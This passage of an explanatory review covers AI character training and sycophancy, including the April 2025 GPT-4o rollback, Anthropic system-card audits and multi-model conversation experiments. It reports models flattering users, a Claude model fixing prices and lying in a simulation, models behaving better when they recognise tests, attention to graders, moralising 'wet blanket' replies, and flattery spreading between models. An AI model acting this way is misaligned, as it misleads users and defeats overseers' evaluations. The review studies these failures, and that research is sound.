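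In the last stage, the student wrote 1,000 responses to each of ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a long biography of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts was meant to teach the student details of its new character that the constitution left out. In one transcript, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

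Preference optimisation is thus one way to build a character deliberately. Each dataset has a single written standard, which avoids the mixture of standards described in the fragmentation argument. But DPO can still transfer traits that no one meant to teach, as Blank and colleagues found with other teachers. A student might therefore learn GLM's tendency to give in to users along with its jokes.

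### How firmly the character holds

Maiya and colleagues first tested which traits the models preferred to express. They gave the model a system prompt with two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructed it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model inferred the choice from the answer. The researchers used 25,000 such answers to rank about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on a constitution for a loving character.

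Training also suppressed traits opposed to the intended ones, even though the constitutions mostly described what the character should do. This fits the idea that traits change together. The experiment also shows that one consistent standard can bring different models to a similar character. It doesn't show that inconsistent standards would fail, because no constitution was deliberately contradictory.

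To measure robustness, the researchers gave the models 500 new prompts and added instructions to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then tried to identify the intended character from each answer. Models with only a system prompt often returned to the generic assistant. Activation steering was much more robust than a system prompt in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Character training did best on average, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

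In another test, the original model answered a question as it usually would, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines how many in-character answers it found with how often it was right.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-generated reflection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

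The extra stage clearly helped the models keep their character after an answer in another voice. The reason is less clear, because the full method also used more training data. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount and source of the reflections to find out. The test also covers only one follow-up turn, so it provides little evidence about long conversations.

A judge model rated the fully trained models' answers more coherent than those of prompted models in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. The rates against steered models were 78%, 94% and 82%. "Coherent" here means that a single answer makes sense and fits its prompt, not that the model keeps the same values across contexts. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher whose answers the models had learned to imitate, and the researchers acknowledge that model-based grading may be circular.

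General ability changed little for most characters. The paper describes the malicious character as the only notable exception, but in its results Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. The same characters left Gemma's score unchanged or slightly higher. A pleasant or ethical character description therefore does not guarantee that a model will stay as truthful as before.

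Most of these tests measure how a model speaks. When asked where to buy steroids, Llama's caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all refused, each in a different voice. A recognisable voice is part of a persona, but it doesn't establish that the model will act on the values it expresses. Han and colleagues found that persona prompts changed self-reports far more than behaviour, and a comparable test of character-trained models would show whether training closes that gap. Robustness also doesn't indicate a good character, since the same method made the malicious one harder to dislodge.

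### What companies intend and what they have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Lambert explains in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that Anthropic added character training with Claude 3 in 2024 to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, says that Claude writes the user queries for this training and ranks its own answers.

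Anthropic's current constitution for Claude is much longer than the company's earlier lists of principles, and it gives reasons for the traits and values it describes. Marks and colleagues see it as an attempt to create a new kind of character for models to draw on, since fiction offers few examples of an AI that is comfortable with being switched off or modified.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out the behaviour the company wants from its models. Lambert values such a document because it states the developers' goal, so outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with it. A list of training principles would be less revealing, since it describes an intermediate step towards that goal. He adds that outsiders don't know how much effort developers put into making their models follow these documents. A model thoroughly trained to follow a mediocre specification could be more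 predictable than one barely trained to follow an excellent specification.

There is good evidence that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on its document. Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got the model to reproduce text from the document that was not in the system prompt. Askell then confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in supervised learning. But a model can memorise a description of a character without behaving like that character.

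Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The intended candour seems to depend considerably on the topic. When instructed to maximise profit in a business simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. An honest character should have found another way to follow the instructions.

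OpenAI has reported results for a narrower part of character, compliance with particular policies. Its deliberative alignment method trains a model to recall written safety policies and reason about them before answering. OpenAI reported that this generalised well to unfamiliar cases. When it applied the method to rules against scheming, covert actions became much rarer, but some serious failures remained. The models also became better at recognising tests, which may account for part of the improvement. Neither company's figures compare the same model with and without character training across all the traits it was meant to acquire.

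## Released assistants in long conversations and in public use

The best-documented change in a released assistant's manner is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Most of what outsiders know about the update comes from two accounts by OpenAI, a short statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer explanation published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

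### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Much of the problem was therefore social sycophancy, which tests of factual accuracy don't detect.

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, it ran supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users liked the answers. The weight given to each signal affects the model's behaviour. Teams often tested small training changes separately and then combined them in one model.

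The April update changed how user feedback, memory and more recent data were used. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

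The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect together. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a candid reply or a flattering one, β is 0.1, and the total reward is 0.4 higher for the candid reply. The optimal model is candid 98% of the time. If each of three changes reduces that difference by 0.15, one change lowers the rate to 92%, two to 73%, and all three to 38%. A team that tested each change alone would see only the fall from 98% to 92%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial individually.

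### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. In a small trial, the company compared users' thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the update. But if users reward agreement in the moment, a trial that measures their approval will have the same bias as a reward signal built from that approval. Cheng and colleagues' participants also gave higher ratings to a model that approved of their behavior.

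Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. The company gave the positive metrics more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

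The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its initial statement also included plans to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer several default personalities. This choice would let people avoid a manner they dislike, but some may choose the personality that flatters them.

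### What the rollback can establish

The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI reports more balanced answers from the restored version. This is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show that the thumbs ratings did, because the rollback reversed every change at once. To isolate their effect, OpenAI would have had to train a version with every change except the ratings and compare it with the full update. Neither account reports such a comparison, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment.

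OpenAI also changed its emphasis between the two accounts, first blaming too much attention to short-term feedback and later a combination of changes. In the initial statement, it described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so it is unclear how much of the feedback signal in the April update was new.

Training may not have been the only cause. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* notes that Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick had pointed to a change in the system prompt that might have contributed. OpenAI's first fix was also a change to the system prompt. An outsider who notices a change in ChatGPT's character can't tell whether OpenAI has changed the weights, the prompt or the information stored about the user.

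According to OpenAI, one reward signal was restraining sycophancy, and adding others weakened that restraint. If so, the case doesn't show that preference training always increases sycophancy. The explanation is consistent with the covariance theorem, under which the same method can raise or lower agreement depending on what the reward favours. The case also involves users rating their own conversations, so it is weaker evidence about comparisons by contractors or AI judges.

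### Sycophancy and character in system cards

Developers now publish some of their pre-release tests in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, describes a broad behavioural audit. An investigator model runs about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results and restart a conversation. A judge model then scores the behaviour on several dozen measures, each with a maximum of 10.

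The audit defines sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition" and scores encouragement of a user's delusions separately. Other measures cover warmth, condescension, consistency across repeated scenarios, agreement between a model's self-description and its behaviour, and the loss of good character traits during very long interactions. These measures relate much more closely to persona than a test of factual questions does. But the judge scores every session on nearly every measure, so a model's sycophancy score depends partly on how many scenarios give it an opportunity to flatter. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

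On this audit, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models, but it did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth, humour and a "wet blanket" measure of discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies. In an earlier comparison, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but showed slightly more wet-blanket behaviour. These results suggest that evaluators should check for excessive criticism when sycophancy scores fall, just as they should check for stubbornness when they test resistance to pressure. Two comparisons don't establish a trade-off, though, and the models differed in many other ways.

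A model may also flatter users less while deferring more to an application's developer, who usually writes the system prompt. When a system prompt told Mythos 5.1 to assert something it recognized as false, it complied more often than recent Claude models did if it judged the harm to be low.

Not every measure improves with each release. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. It also did worse on supporting users' autonomy and on being good for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

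The audit has other limits. The investigators were Mythos 5 and a variant of it trained only to be helpful, and Mythos 5 was also the judge, so the audit may not count habits that Mythos 5 shares with its successor as faults. Most sessions are in English, and Anthropic lists very long conversations among the audit's possible blind spots.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the audit as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines this problem in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript. In 43% of them, the investigator found evidence linking the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and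 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The effect could be large enough to matter for trends. Suppose a model would be sycophantic in 10% of sessions but always hides this when it recognises a test. With awareness at 32%, the audit would measure a rate of 6.8%. With awareness at 43%, it would measure 5.7%. The score would improve by about a sixth without any change for users. This is an extreme assumption, since many of the affected choices probably have nothing to do with sycophancy, and awareness could also make a model behave worse.

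A model can start paying attention to a grader during training. Anthropic looked for training episodes in which Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. At the end of reinforcement learning, this happened in about 5% of episodes meant to teach alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic thinks that in most of these cases the model doesn't go on to exploit the grader. On training tasks for general capabilities, the rate stayed fairly constant during reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that this stage wasn't steadily teaching the model to think about its graders.

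### Tests based on real use

Anthropic's study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly (quoted in Willison, 2026). These criteria combine capitulation with flattery and social sycophancy, so we can't tell from the overall sycophancy rate of 9% which was most common. The rates were much higher for relationships and spirituality, so the overall rate would change if people asked about different subjects, even if Claude did not change.

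OpenAI has published more about severe failures. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, which more than 170 mental health experts helped to make. The company reports that the update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its intended behaviour. OpenAI compared the updated model with the August version on new tests for emotional reliance and mental health. Language models graded the replies, and a reply passed if it contained nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid.

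Such a test can miss ordinary sycophancy, because a reply that tells a lonely user they are entirely right about a quarrel may be flattering and unhelpful without breaking a policy. A relative reduction also leaves the final rate unknown. An 80% reduction leaves 2% of replies falling short if the original rate was 10%, but 0.2% if it was 1%.

Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* relays OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on these tests, which cover self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Better behaviour in coding tasks doesn't imply that the model will disagree with a user about a relationship.

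### One assistant made of several models

A released assistant may use more than one model. OpenAI has redirected some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, and has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. These measures can reduce harm without making the original model less sycophantic.

Anthropic tested the effect of such switching. When a safety classifier blocks Fable 5.1 on a request about cybersecurity, for example, an older model can continue the conversation. In about 720 sessions with these safeguards on, several behavioural scores were slightly worse because the replacement was less well aligned. The user sees one assistant throughout, but its character may change partway through because the model has changed, rather than because either model has drifted.

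In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) argues that the design of language models makes a persistent character impossible, however developers train them. A model keeps no state between calls, so the application has to resend the conversation each time, and anything that no longer fits in the context window is lost. Products described as having memory usually store notes outside the model and insert them into later prompts. If the application fails to retrieve a note about a user's food allergy, the model may suggest a dangerous meal.

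This is a good reason not to blame preference training for every inconsistency, but it is less persuasive as an explanation of sycophancy. In one of Natangelo's examples, a model says that vaccines don't cause autism, then gives way three turns later when the user disagrees. The earlier answer would normally still be in the prompt, so forgetting can't explain the change. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often either failure occurs.

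### Drift and repeated objections

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reviews earlier work on long exchanges. A 2024 study by Li and others had copies of Llama 2 70B, a model now several generations old, talk to each other and found significant drift from the assigned persona within eight rounds. Later measurements of models' internal activity linked drift to the subject of the conversation as well as its length.

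Ko and Geiping also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that the loss of accuracy caused by sycophancy compounds over several turns. A test with one objection is not enough to predict the total loss. Suppose a model gives up 10% of its correct answers after one objection. If every correct answer has an independent 10% chance of being given up at each objection, the model will give up about 88% of them after 20 objections. If the model instead gives up a tenth of them at the first objection and never gives up the rest, the total will stay at 10% however many times the user objects. Real models probably fall between these cases, since they are much more likely to give up some answers than others.

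### Conversations between models

Ko and Geiping ran their own experiment without a human user. They had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The two speakers were either copies of the same model or different models. Each received the same kind of brief, with reasons for its assigned side.

A separate network turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers. The researchers subtracted the average for each topic so that the remaining differences would reflect the speaker more than the topic. Copies of the same model began in a region shared with the other models and gradually moved towards a region of their own. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, a term borrowed from physics for the states a system tends to settle into.

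Ko and Geiping's main score is weak evidence that the regions are separate. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models pass. But that average squared distance always equals the sum of the two groups' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can't fall below 1. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. Four of the models score below 2, and the highest score is 4.08, for Gemini Flash.

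Other checks support the finding better. Selected conversations ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them with different random seeds, and the models still separated when both speakers had a neutral role. The models also differed recognisably in manner. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 1 on several traits. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others (0.33, against 0.12 for the next model). Grok 4.1 scored lowest for agreement (0.12). Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, scored 0.84 for agreement and only 0.03 for rebuttal, even though it was instructed to take opposite sides.

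When different models talked to each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. The figure ranged from 68% for a pair of small GPT models to slightly below zero for Grok paired with Gemini Flash. The table shows how far each of four models moved on average, as a fraction of the distance between the two partners' usual endpoints.

| Model | Movement towards the partner | Movement in other directions |
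|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Each model moved further in other directions than towards its partner, so the partner's usual manner explains only part of the change. Some movement towards the partner would also appear by chance, because the researchers measure it from a final reply that varies between runs and use that same reply as one end of the line to the partner. If the reply happens to be unusually far from the partner, an ordinary second run will look like movement towards the partner.

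The ratings of individual traits give clearer evidence of influence. Models commented more on the conversation when paired with Claude Haiku, and they flattered more when paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. Flattery can spread between assistants even when no human is taking part, so a candid model may become less candid when it works with a flattering one.

A model's stated opinion can change while its recognisable voice persists. After each turn, the models rated their own position from 1 to 5. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality whichever side they had to defend, and GPT sometimes moved from opposing a statement to supporting it. Grok stayed strongly supportive. When given neutral roles, each model settled at its own level and did not become steadily more extreme.

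Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 report that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a pattern known as the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Scott Alexander suggested that each copy slightly amplifies the other's positive tone. If each turn strengthened the tone by 10%, it would be almost seven times as strong after 20 turns. Opinions stayed steady in the debates, however, so such amplification doesn't affect everything a model expresses.

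The experiment can't show that preference optimisation caused any of these habits, because it includes no base models or intermediate checkpoints. Most of the models were small versions, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. Two models talking to each other may also settle into patterns that a human user would interrupt by bringing new information, changing the subject or stopping when bored.

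### Reports of serious harm

Several cases have drawn attention to the risks of long emotional conversations with AI systems. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful death lawsuit over a US teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. The company also committed to improving its replies to users who show warning signs of a mental health crisis.

Georgetown Law wrote its *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update in response to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling."

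The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and incidents like these come to public attention because they are severe. They can't show how often an assistant reinforces a delusion, or whether the same person would have come to harm without it. A court's finding against OpenAI also wouldn't establish that preference training produced the behaviour. But rare harm can involve many people. If one in 100,000 weekly users had been affected at the time of the GPT-4o update, that would have been 5,000 people a week.

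### Whether sycophancy is becoming manageable

Evidence from released assistants has an advantage over most training experiments because it concerns models that people use. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't connect a result to a particular stage of training. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release of Claude Mythos 5, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the training data or methods. The system card for Mythos 5.1 says only that post-training aimed to make the model behave according to its constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the description of training for the next version.

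Independent checks are still limited. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, but it doesn't test the models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested several models released in 2026 and found that Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggested answers far more often than Opus 5 did. Some of those suggestions were correct, but the result qualifies Anthropic's report of progress in Sonnet 5. It shows that a model can improve on a broad audit of excessive praise and agreement and still be easy to sway on a multiple-choice question.

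The evidence that sycophancy is manageable therefore varies by the kind of sycophancy. It is strongest for open flattery and excessive agreement, where Anthropic reports declines between versions, and for dangerous replies to people in distress, where OpenAI reports large declines. Both companies tested their own models, and neither decline shows that the problem is close to solved. For personal guidance, Anthropic found rates of sycophancy on relationships and spirituality that are high enough to matter, and a single measurement can't establish a trend. Current models still vary widely in how often they defer to a suggested answer.

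The evidence is weakest for capitulation and changes of character over long conversations, where Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has limited coverage. The GPT-4o rollback shows that a developer can reverse a sudden change within days once users notice it. A gradual increase in sycophancy over several releases would be harder to detect, because each version would seem normal to people used to the previous one.
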